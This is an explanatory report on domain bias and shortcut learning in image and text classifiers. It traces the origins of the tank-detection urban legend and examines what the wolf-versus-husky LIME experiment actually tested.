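# Incomplete descriptions of the operating domain as a source of bias in machine learning: the tank-detection story, the wolf-versus-husky classifier and the case for uniform coverage

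## Operating domains, training data and domain bias

Domain bias in machine learning is a systematic difference between the data a model learns from and the conditions in which people use it. If all the photographs of one class were taken on sunny days and all those of another on cloudy days, a model can separate the two by brightness without learning anything about the objects. It will then do well on other photographs from the same collection and badly elsewhere. Two widely circulated examples are the story of a neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks and a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Under current safety guidance for vehicles and aircraft, developers should show that their data cover the conditions of use.

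### How a classifier learns from examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into categories, using a rule learned from examples rather than written by its developers. The developers collect the examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each one, and run a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce the error between its answers and the labels, as measured by a loss function. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) observes that the data therefore encode the requirements for the model. If developers want it to recognise a cow on a beach, the examples have to be ones where recognising the cow reduces the loss more than recognising grass does.

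The loss function depends only on whether the answer was right, so a network can learn to use any property of the input that predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the training data, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location, and nothing in the data indicated which rule was intended. A person would use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between location and category.

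Location in this example is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the collected data but not under all conditions of use. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails where that feature no longer predicts the label.

Formal definitions differ in ways that matter. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part and a spurious part and compare what each adds to the prediction of the label *y*:

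In training: P(*y* | core, spurious) ≠ P(*y* | core)

In deployment: P(*y* | core, spurious) = P(*y* | core)

This definition requires the spurious part to carry information in training that the core part lacks. It would exclude the stars and moons, where shape already determines the label and location adds nothing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a criterion that covers them, which is that within each class, the core features have the same distribution in training and testing and the spurious features do not. Some researchers apply "shortcut" more broadly, to any feature that small adversarial changes can upset. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) records both this usage and the one adopted here.

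Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, imagine a collection in which every cat sits indoors beside a food bowl and every dog stands outside against a green background. The bowl is a source of bias if the task is to tell cats from dogs, but a good clue if the task is to detect animals that are eating.

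### The operating domain and its written description

The operating domain is the full set of conditions in which a system has to work. Writers also call it the "operational domain" or the "operational space". Ashmore and colleagues place it inside the larger set of all inputs that a model can accept. A model for small grey-scale images will accept any grid of pixels of the right size, including pure noise, but its operating domain contains only the images its camera might produce in use. Ashmore and colleagues include pictures taken with a fly on the lens, because the fly is part of the environment, but assign a cracked lens to a separate domain of failures, because the crack is a fault in the system.

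An operating parameter is a condition that varies in use. For image data, Cappi and colleagues list brightness, weather, viewing angle, distance, occlusion and sensor settings, among others. For aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adds parameters for the aircraft itself, such as altitude and speed, and for its health, such as whether the system should still work after a sensor has failed.

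The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the operating domain, given as parameters with their ranges. The term comes from the car industry, where BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system, including limits on geography and time of day. Kaakai and colleagues instead treat the operational domain as a specification too, and the ODD as the part of it allocated to one component. For bias, the important distinction is between the conditions that occur and those written down. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the ODD of a machine-learning component also provides the framework for selecting and collecting its data, so conditions left out of the ODD can easily be missing from the data.

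### Three kinds of gap

For convenience, this report sorts these omissions into three kinds. The three kinds are not a standard taxonomy, but each has a counterpart in the literature.

The specification for a camera system may require it to work by day and night, which makes light level a parameter, but not mention raindrops on the lens. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) acknowledges that most features do not appear in the high-level specification, and that it is hard to judge in advance which ones will matter to an algorithm that the team may not yet have chosen. When a parameter is missing, some data points lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) as written but would have fallen outside it if the description had included that parameter. Kaakai and colleagues call these "novelty" points.

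A description of the operating domain can include a parameter but give it too narrow a range. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component for the take-off phase that is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, although heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed on take-off and the true limit in operation is Mach 0.5. The omission is discovered only in service. In the same example, the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above because they have too little data for take-offs below sea level. This restriction is more benign because it is documented, so the rest of the system can respect it.

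**A parameter can be fully sampled and still be correlated with the label.** CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, includes both men and women, with and without blond hair, but very few blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that models trained on it to detect blond hair typically learn to use the "man" feature. Every value of both parameters is present, but one combination is rare. Position in the frame can also be correlated with the label. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes data for a drone detector in which most targets approach from far away along the camera's axis, and warns that a network could learn to associate the presence of a target with the centre of the image.

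Unlisted parameters are a common cause of missing combinations. The people collecting data can set quotas for a listed parameter, but the values of an unlisted one depend on where, when and by whom each class was photographed, and those circumstances often differ between classes. In the cats-and-dogs example, the cats are indoors because cats are easiest to photograph at home, not because anyone planned it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a pneumonia detector could recognise the hospital from details such as a metal token visible on the X-ray. Since hospitals differed in how many of their patients had pneumonia, the token helped to predict the diagnosis. Few people listing operating parameters for chest X-rays would have thought of the token.

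Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, supplies the mathematics under the name of sample selection bias. Let *v* = 1 mean that an example entered the collection, and let *c* be a condition such as being indoors. By Bayes' rule, the relation between condition and label in the collected data is

P(*y* | *c*, *v* = 1) = P(*y* | *c*) × P(*v* = 1 | *y*, *c*) / P(*v* = 1 | *c*)

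If the chance of selection depends only on the condition, the fraction equals one and the relation stays the same, but if the chance also depends on the label, the relation changes. Suppose that when the classifier is in use, cats and dogs are equally common and each is indoors half the time, but the collectors keep 90% of the indoor cats and outdoor dogs they find and only 10% of the rest.

| Combination | Share in use | Share in the collected data | Result of the rule "indoors means cat" |
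|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 25% | 45% | Right |
| Cat outdoors | 25% | 5% | Wrong |
| Dog indoors | 25% | 5% | Wrong |
| Dog outdoors | 25% | 45% | Right |

The rule is right for 90% of the collected images but only 50% of those met in use, which is no better than chance. Half the collected images show cats and half were taken indoors, so checking each parameter separately would not reveal the problem. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and condition where the model does worst, does reveal it, because it is zero for this rule.

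Uniform coverage means sampling every range of the operating parameters, and ideally every combination with every class, equally often. Representativeness means sampling conditions in the proportions in which they occur in use. The two coincide in the table only because its figures for use are equal. A representative set of cow photographs would mostly show cows on grass, so a model could still learn to use grass to identify cows. Completeness means having data for every relevant part of the operating domain, however rare. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties completeness to measurable dimensions of the domain, which is practical but leaves any unlisted parameter unchecked.

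### Overfitting, class imbalance and covariate shift

Domain bias is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model gives the right output on the training examples but the wrong one on fresh examples from the same source, for instance because it has memorised individual pictures. A shortcut, in the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, also works on fresh examples from the same source and fails only on data that differ systematically from them. The two problems therefore need different remedies. More data of the same kind makes memorising harder, but it does not correct a bias such as cats always being photographed indoors. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

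Class imbalance is a difference in the number of examples per class. Ashmore and colleagues treat it as a property of the dataset alone, whereas completeness compares the dataset with the world in which the system will work. The collection in the table is perfectly balanced but badly biased. A collection with nine dogs for every cat, with half the photographs of each animal taken indoors and half outdoors, would be imbalanced, but the background would not help a classifier tell them apart. Imbalance is also simpler to correct. Storkey notes that practitioners often introduce or remove it on purpose by discarding examples of the common class, and that they can then reweight the model's outputs because they know the proportions. They can't do this for a condition that nobody recorded, because they don't know its proportions.

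Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur while the relation between input and label, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that uses recent smoking habits to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for someone who smokes as before, so a model that had learned the correct relation is still correct.

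The boundary between covariate shift and domain bias is less clear than this suggests. If *x* stands for the whole image, an outdoor cat is a cat both before and after deployment, so P(*y* | *x*) is unchanged, and a dataset without outdoor cats differs from the world by covariate shift in the formal sense. But such a dataset does not determine P(*y* | *x*) for outdoor cats, so the model has to extrapolate, and relying on the background can lead it to do so wrongly. Domain bias concerns this limit on what a model can learn from the dataset, while covariate shift describes only how the two sets of inputs differ.

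### Held-out tests and field tests

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a part of the collection set aside at random before training so that it follows the same distribution as the training data. Because the distributions match, the test can detect overfitting but not a shortcut. If 90% of the indoor animals in the collection are cats, then about 90% of the indoor animals in the held-out part are cats too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell the intended rule from the shortcut on such data, since both give the right answers.

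The model with the higher held-out score can even be the worse one when the problems change. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their size, so stretching the values unevenly doesn't affect which one wins, but it does change some of the numerical features that the model takes as input. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on ordinary held-out problems, where 1 is perfect prediction, but only 0.23 on stretched versions of the same problems. A second model, restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged, scored 0.45 on both.

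A field test uses data collected separately, under the conditions of use. Accidental patterns in the training data may be absent from this new data, so the test can expose a rule that depends on them. Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue-slide images, imitates a field test by taking its training images from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth, where samples may be collected and stained differently.

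Newly collected data may still share the bias of the training data, however. A team that goes back to the same site with the same camera at the same hour will probably reproduce that bias, and an unlisted parameter may stay constant through both rounds of collection. Accuracy may also fall even if the model uses no shortcut, because the new conditions are harder, as when an object is barely visible at dusk. Tanaka and colleagues could attribute the fall in their score to a shortcut only because the correct answers had provably stayed the same. For algorithms that do respond to the size of the values, they accept that a drop might instead mean the model had failed to follow a real change in those answers.

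## The tank-detection story and its sources

In the best-known version of the tank story, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in 2008, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

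Yudkowsky added that he had never tracked down an original source. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who searched for one for more than five years without success, concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the events probably never happened. His essay quotes more than twenty versions of the story, along with two recollections of 1960s research that may have started it.

### Versions from 1992 to 2012

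The earliest printed version that Gwern found is in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI research, and his brother Stuart call the story a "legend" and set it in the early days of the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s. In their version, the army photographs a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network correctly sorts pictures it did not see in training, but fails on a further batch from the same wood. The earlier pictures with tanks had been taken in sunshine and those without tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers used the story to make a point about common sense rather than data collection, arguing that a network would have to share the human brain's structure and socialisation before it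 generalised as people do.

Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell retold the story in 1994, in a tutorial on using neural networks to analyse chemical spectra. In their version, too, the tanks were in sunshine, but they credited the story to the BBC science programme *Horizon*. Hubert Dreyfus had told a similar story in another BBC series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, in November 1991, so either the story appeared in both programmes or the three misremembered the title. Goodacre, Neal and Kell concluded that training and test sets should cover the variation in every property relevant to the problem, which is close to what safety guidance now recommends.

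The computer scientist Fernando Pereira wrote about it the same year in RISKS, an online digest of computing failures. In his version, a US defence contractor reports excellent results, the client supplies new images, and the network turns out to have learned average brightness. Pereira asked whether this had really happened or was "urban folklore".

Fraser's *Neural Network Follies* (1998) moved the story to the 1980s and added that the Pentagon wanted to fit its tanks with cameras that would warn the crew of enemies behind trees. In Andrew Ilachinski's *Cellular Automata* (2001), the network learned to detect the time of day. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in a 2011 video that the film processing was to blame. In Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to AI (2012), the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer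 returned after lunch to photograph the scenes without tanks.

| Version | When it is set | Photographs | Telltale feature | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | The same wood with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sunshine) | New pictures from the same wood |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Not given | Forest scenes with and without tanks | Weather (tanks in sunshine) | A new set of pictures |
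| Pereira, 1994 | Not given | Scenes with tanks mostly hidden by vegetation | Average brightness | New images from the client |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | 100 with tanks, 100 without | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | New photographs for the Pentagon |
| Ilachinski, 2001 | "Recently" | Tanks in grassland and swamps, concrete without tanks | Time of day (tanks in shadow or under cloud) | Images outside the training set |
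| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Not given | 100 with tanks, 100 without | Weather (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | Perceptron research, no date | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two rolls of film developed differently | The researchers found out within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Not given | The same range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows | The network detected a tank that was out of sight |

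Five of these eight versions specify the weather. Two have the tanks in sunshine, and three have them under cloud or in shadow. In Gwern's collection, the versions printed up to 1997 that specify the weather all have the tanks in sunshine. Fraser is the first to put them under cloud, and most later writers who contrast tanks with empty scenery do the same. He is also the first to specify 100 photographs of each kind, with half of them locked away for testing. A computer architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur (2003) and Yudkowsky's version both repeat these numbers, the cloudy weather and the Pentagon's suspicion. Both seem to derive from Fraser or from a source he also used.

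Other versions of the story change the task. In a 2000 software tutorial, the network has to tell Soviet tanks photographed in sunshine from American tanks photographed under cloud. In 2017, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio told the *New York Times* a version with the American tanks in sunshine and the Russian tanks under cloud. In Katherine Hayles's 2006 version, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood cut-outs. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with the network controlling unmanned tanks that "start firing like crazy" on overcast days.

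### Overfitting or domain bias

The versions also differ in the kind of failure they describe. A network that had learned brightness as a shortcut would pass a held-out test and fail on photographs taken separately. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Pereira, Fraser and Yudkowsky all describe this sequence, so their versions are about domain bias. The score they report is also roughly what such a network would get. If the Pentagon took all its photographs on one sunny day and half of them showed tanks, a network that had learned "cloudy means tank" would always answer "no tank" and be right half the time.

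Ilachinski leaves out the successful held-out test. His network learns every image in the database and then does no better than chance on "other images that were not part of the original training set". If those images came from the same collection, a rule based on the time of day would still have worked, so the failure was overfitting. His explanation, the time of day, makes sense only if the second batch was taken under different conditions, which he does not mention. A version by Dennis Polis (2012) has the same gap. A reader who learns the story in this form could easily conclude, wrongly, that a held-out test protects against domain bias.

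In Minsky's and Whitby's versions, nobody takes new photographs. Minsky's researchers discover that one set of pictures is slightly darker because its film was developed differently. In Whitby's version, the network answers "tank" for a picture in which a dune completely hides the tank. The answer is correct, but nothing visible in the picture could justify it, and the older members of the laboratory become suspicious.

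### Two traces from the 1960s

The story may have a background in real research. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a classifier for finding complex targets in aerial photographs. Kanal and Randall worked at the Philco Corporation in Pennsylvania, and Laveen Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword. The classifier consisted of threshold units, each of which computed a weighted sum of its inputs and responded if the sum was high enough. The first layer took its inputs from small, overlapping areas of the image, and further layers combined the results. Kanal's group calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of adjusting them step by step in training.

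According to Kanal, the method worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. He says the money promised for the next stage went to a different group, which worked on optical filtering, and he mentions no embarrassing failure.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that this classifier could have learned brightness. A 1962 report by Harley, Bryan, Kanal and colleagues, which Gwern quotes, discusses processing the images with a Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness of each point with a measure of how far it differs from its surroundings. In its usual digital form, where *f*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the pixel at position (*x*, *y*), it is

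*L*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*+1, *y*) + *f*(*x*−1, *y*) + *f*(*x*, *y*+1) + *f*(*x*, *y*−1) − 4*f*(*x*, *y*)

If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount *b*, the four neighbours add 4*b* and the last term subtracts 4*b*, so *L* does not change. A classifier that receives only *L* cannot distinguish a picture from a uniformly brighter copy of it. The report notes that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

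This would rule out Pereira's version, and Minsky's too if the difference in development made one roll uniformly darker. It wouldn't rule out Dreyfus's or Whitby's, because the Laplacian keeps sharp local changes such as the edge of a shadow. Gwern argues against these two versions on the grounds that the photographs in the 1964 paper seem to have been taken in similar, possibly controlled lighting and from too low an altitude for clouds to appear. He also maintains that the researchers built their training set in a way that avoided the problem, though he admits that he finds the paper's description of the processing somewhat opaque.

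The other trace is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in February 2013. Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he remarked that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin does not mention a reply from the speaker or any test of his suggestion.

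### Gwern's account of the origin

Gwern joins the two traces into a history in seven steps, which differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them.

1. Kanal and Randall's work is presented at a meeting in the early 1960s, with Fredkin in the audience. Kanal's foreword documents the work, and Fredkin's email documents a talk about tanks. Their being the same project is conjecture.
2. Fredkin asks whether the network has learned brightness. The evidence is his own memory, some fifty years later. Gwern calls the remark a question, but Fredkin recalled telling the room that the answer was obvious.
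3. The speaker cannot settle the matter on the spot. This is conjecture, and so is Gwern's tentative suggestion that the remark prompted the black-and-white images in the 1964 paper.
4. Fredkin or others in the audience repeat the anecdote, and the possible flaw turns into an actual one. No record of these conversations supports this step.
5. Nobody contradicts the rumour, because the Army has classified the reports and ended the work. Kanal confirms the classification and the loss of funding, but not that there was a rumour to contradict.
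6. People who retell the story invent what is missing, such as how the researchers found out. The published versions show this happening from the 1990s onwards, and Gwern assumes that it happened before then too.
7. Hubert Dreyfus publishes the story in 1992, and it spreads from there. The publication is a fact. Gwern also observes that citations, where writers give any, lead to Dreyfus or another recent source and stop. But the cloudy tanks and the 200 photographs of the popular version are not in Dreyfus.

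### Evidence against the reconstruction

The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is the weakest part. Fredkin remembered a random net that learned from examples, but Kanal's group designed its network statistically and avoided step-by-step training. By 1962 the group also knew how to remove brightness from an image, so one of its members could have answered Fredkin immediately, unless the talk took place earlier. Other laboratories were working on similar problems, and Fredkin could have heard a talk by almost anyone in the field. Murray (1961), for example, spoke at a meeting in Washington that March about experiments with perceptrons on tasks typical of interpreting aerial photographs.

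Gwern considers the possibility that the story comes from some other military project and replies that such projects would have left traces, including reports declassified since. At least one such report exists. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, describes a trainable system tested on tanks against natural terrain and other man-made objects. It classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds correctly, or 84.3% overall. If that average is weighted by the number of samples, about five in six of them were tanks, and a system that always answered "tank" would have scored 83%. The engineers suspected that they had "over-trained" the system by continuing until it made no errors on the training examples, but nothing connects this problem to the weather. The report shows that Kanal's project was not the only possible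 source, but it does not support the story itself.

Minsky's account is the most awkward for Gwern because Minsky described an actual error with a specific cause. He told it after a story about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from those by music students. Minsky noticed that the notes in one corner of the page revealed the answer, and the friend confirmed it. In the tank story he names nobody and gives the location only as "one of our research institutions". The Bach story is some evidence that perceptrons relied on such clues, but Minsky seems to be repeating the tank story secondhand. One of his former listeners recalled him telling a version at MIT around 1997 in which the results were classified. If true, that would explain the missing paper, but someone could also have added the detail to account for its absence.

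Readers have contributed their memories. One heard the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network. Another heard it in a master's course in 1990 and remembered reading about a project that confused tanks with their surroundings, because the American tanks stood in the open and the Russian ones in forests. A third recalled that the Army tested an image recognition system for missiles in the 1980s, and that it worked in northern Germany but failed in the desert because it relied on trees. These memories suggest that the story was circulating before Dreyfus printed it, which must be true if Gwern's account is right. The missile tests could be a separate, real failure, but the only source is an anonymous comment made some thirty years later.

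Searches for a document behind the story have mostly failed. The person who posted *Machine learning and unintended consequences* on the forum LessWrong had once come across the source online but could not find it again. A reader there suggested a set of military images collected at Fort Carson in 1993, but another pointed out that Dreyfus and Dreyfus had published the story the year before. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), gave three reasons to think that someone had made the story up: the earliest tellers already hedged, the story flatters listeners by making experts look foolish, and nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to say what happened. His argument about hedging relied partly on the assumption that the events were only five to ten years old in 1992, which he withdrew in 2017 after a reader sent him Kanal and Randall's paper. The participants' silence is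 also weaker evidence if the work was secret and most of them had retired or died by the time anyone asked.

Gwern's confidence varies from "probably never happened" to "definitely not real as usually told". The first seems about right. Most of the details must be false because the versions contradict each other, with the tanks in sunshine in some and under cloud in others, but a simpler event could still lie behind them. Fredkin's email makes it likely that someone raised the suspicion in the 1960s, though it is unknown whether it was true of any network.

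### Whether to keep telling the story

Many people who tell the story doubt that it is true but don't think this matters. Fraser conceded that it might be apocryphal but still called it a perfect illustration. Yudkowsky introduced it as a parable "which might or might not be fact", and Whitby as a famous urban myth. In their defence, the story works as a thought experiment. Whether a held-out test can detect a shortcut is a matter of logic, so a reader can follow the argument from the two sets of photographs to the Pentagon's result without believing that any of it happened. The story is also short and memorable, and requires no mathematics.

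Gwern thinks people should stop telling the story. He argues that discussions of AI risk already contain too much fiction, and that students cannot learn from a myth how common or serious biased data are. Researchers who build tools for finding such errors also need real cases to test them on. He fears, too, that the story makes listeners complacent, because it presents neural networks as toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to diagnose. Only part of his objection depends on his view that modern networks would rarely fail in this way and that badly chosen objectives are the greater danger.

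The fear of complacency is a guess about audiences, and a vivid warning might equally make people more careful. But the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich already knew the story when his insect-recognition project ran into the same trouble, which he called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

A stronger reason for caution is that the disclaimer is easily lost. Hubert Dreyfus called the story a legend in the 1992 paper but, as Kaufman noticed, dropped the word from a nearly identical passage in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year. Null and Lobur's computing textbook describes the project as something the US military did, and the passage was still in the third edition. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* under Incident 293, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", so a count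 of its entries will include the story unless someone reads them. Teachers can still use the example to explain why a held-out test is not enough, if they say plainly that it is invented. It is not evidence that such failures occur, but real datasets with the same flaw, including military ones, can provide that evidence.

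## The wolf-versus-husky classifier and what its study tested

Unlike the tank story, the story of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow has a known source. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe an experiment in which they deliberately made a bad classifier and asked 27 people to judge it. They wanted to see whether people would notice the flaw, first without help and then with LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image on which a prediction depends.

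### The experiment

Ribeiro and his co-authors picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Two of the four combinations of animal and background were therefore missing, and the snow predicted the label as well as the animal did. They trained only a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs came from running each picture through the first layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained. Those early layers respond mostly to local colour and texture, so snow was probably easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

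The participants were graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They saw ten images, evenly split between wolves and huskies, with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but it labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the participants whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the participants the explanations and compared their answers from before and after. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each participant had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

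| Answer | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named the snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It requires only the ability to run a classifier, not access to its internals.

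1. A standard algorithm divides the image into patches of similar, adjoining pixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the category in question, such as "wolf".
4. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the patches that were visible, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original.
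5. It shows the patches with the largest positive weights and greys out the rest.

In step 4, let *x* be the original image, *z* an altered copy and *f*(*z*) the classifier's output for that copy. Let *z*′ be a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one. LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′)², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

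*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of patches with nonzero weights so that a person can understand the result.

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if the snow is visible and 0.1 if it is hidden. The linear model that fits all four combinations of visible and hidden patches is 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × animal. LIME would show the snow and grey out the animal.

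This works because the snow occupies distinct patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint covers the whole image. The same limitation would apply to the network in Pereira's version of the tank story, which had learned average brightness. Greying out any one patch would change the average only a little, so no patch would stand out.

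### What the 27 answers can show

The study is good evidence that people trained in machine learning can recognise a planted shortcut when they see which parts of the image matter to the classifier. At least 13 participants named the snow only after seeing the explanations. The two misclassified animals helped somewhat the 12 who had named it beforehand. The researchers had included those two images deliberately, and a held-out test set chosen in the same way as the training set would not have contained them.

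The effect on trust is harder to interpret because the study had no comparison group that looked at the same ten images a second time without explanations, and nobody judged a sound classifier. The explanations may have helped people distinguish good models from bad ones, or made them more suspicious of any model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the sample as small.

The study cannot show how often a classifier learns snow by accident, because the researchers made the correlation perfect, used very few images and started from features that suited the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls spurious correlations common across popular datasets, but cites other research for this claim. To measure how far a model relies on the background, researchers need to experiment on models that were not deliberately built to fail.

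### From demonstration to accident

The sentence "We trained this bad classifier intentionally" comes near the end of the long paper on the wolf-versus-husky classifier, and it is easy to leave out. In his slides about LIME, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, Singh presents a classifier with "Only 1 mistake!" and then writes that "we've built a great snow detector". The slides do not mention that the flaw was intentional, although Singh may have told his audience.

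The data scientist Evgeniy Nikolaychuk told the story as an accident in *Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do*, a 2017 interview with his employer, the telecoms company VEON. He said that a neural network meant to learn the differences between dogs and wolves learned instead that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass. He then told the tank story and said that models pick up such biases "quite often". In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern compares Nikolaychuk's wolf story with the paper and concludes that he misremembered.

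The example also appears in the literature on safety certification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, cites the "well-known snow background" as a bias specific to the data used to build a model. This is accurate and correctly referenced, but the paper doesn't mention that the photographs were chosen for their backgrounds, and it goes straight on to the sources of bias in industrial data. A reader would naturally take the husky classifier for a case of careless data collection.

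Even specialists in explanation methods shorten the story this way. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write that LIME showed that an Inception model relied on snow, but they leave out the logistic regression and the hand-picked images.

The same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues also describes a classifier that became biased by accident. They trained it to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups. It scored 94% on held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, which the researchers collected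 separately, the classifier scored 57.3%. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on held-out posts but 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing between the two by held-out score would have meant choosing the worse model.

Nobody had planted these words, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same weakness. According to Singh, up to 89% of people recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, chose the better of the two versions when they compared explanations of both. But their task was easier than a real audit because they knew they had to choose between two models and could see both.

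### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The husky and newsgroup results raised the hope that developers could find unlisted parameters by inspecting a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they could. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a tag the hospital added.

To create such models, Adebayo and colleagues planted one of three features in the training images of a single category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers then added the feature to images that a model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as reliant on the feature if more than 85% of these images switched to the category that had carried it in training. They counted a model as sound only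 if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three features.

The study examined several kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that matter to a prediction, as LIME does with patches, although the four heatmap methods in the study calculate importance differently. TCAV estimates how strongly a category depends on a concept, which the user defines with a set of example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

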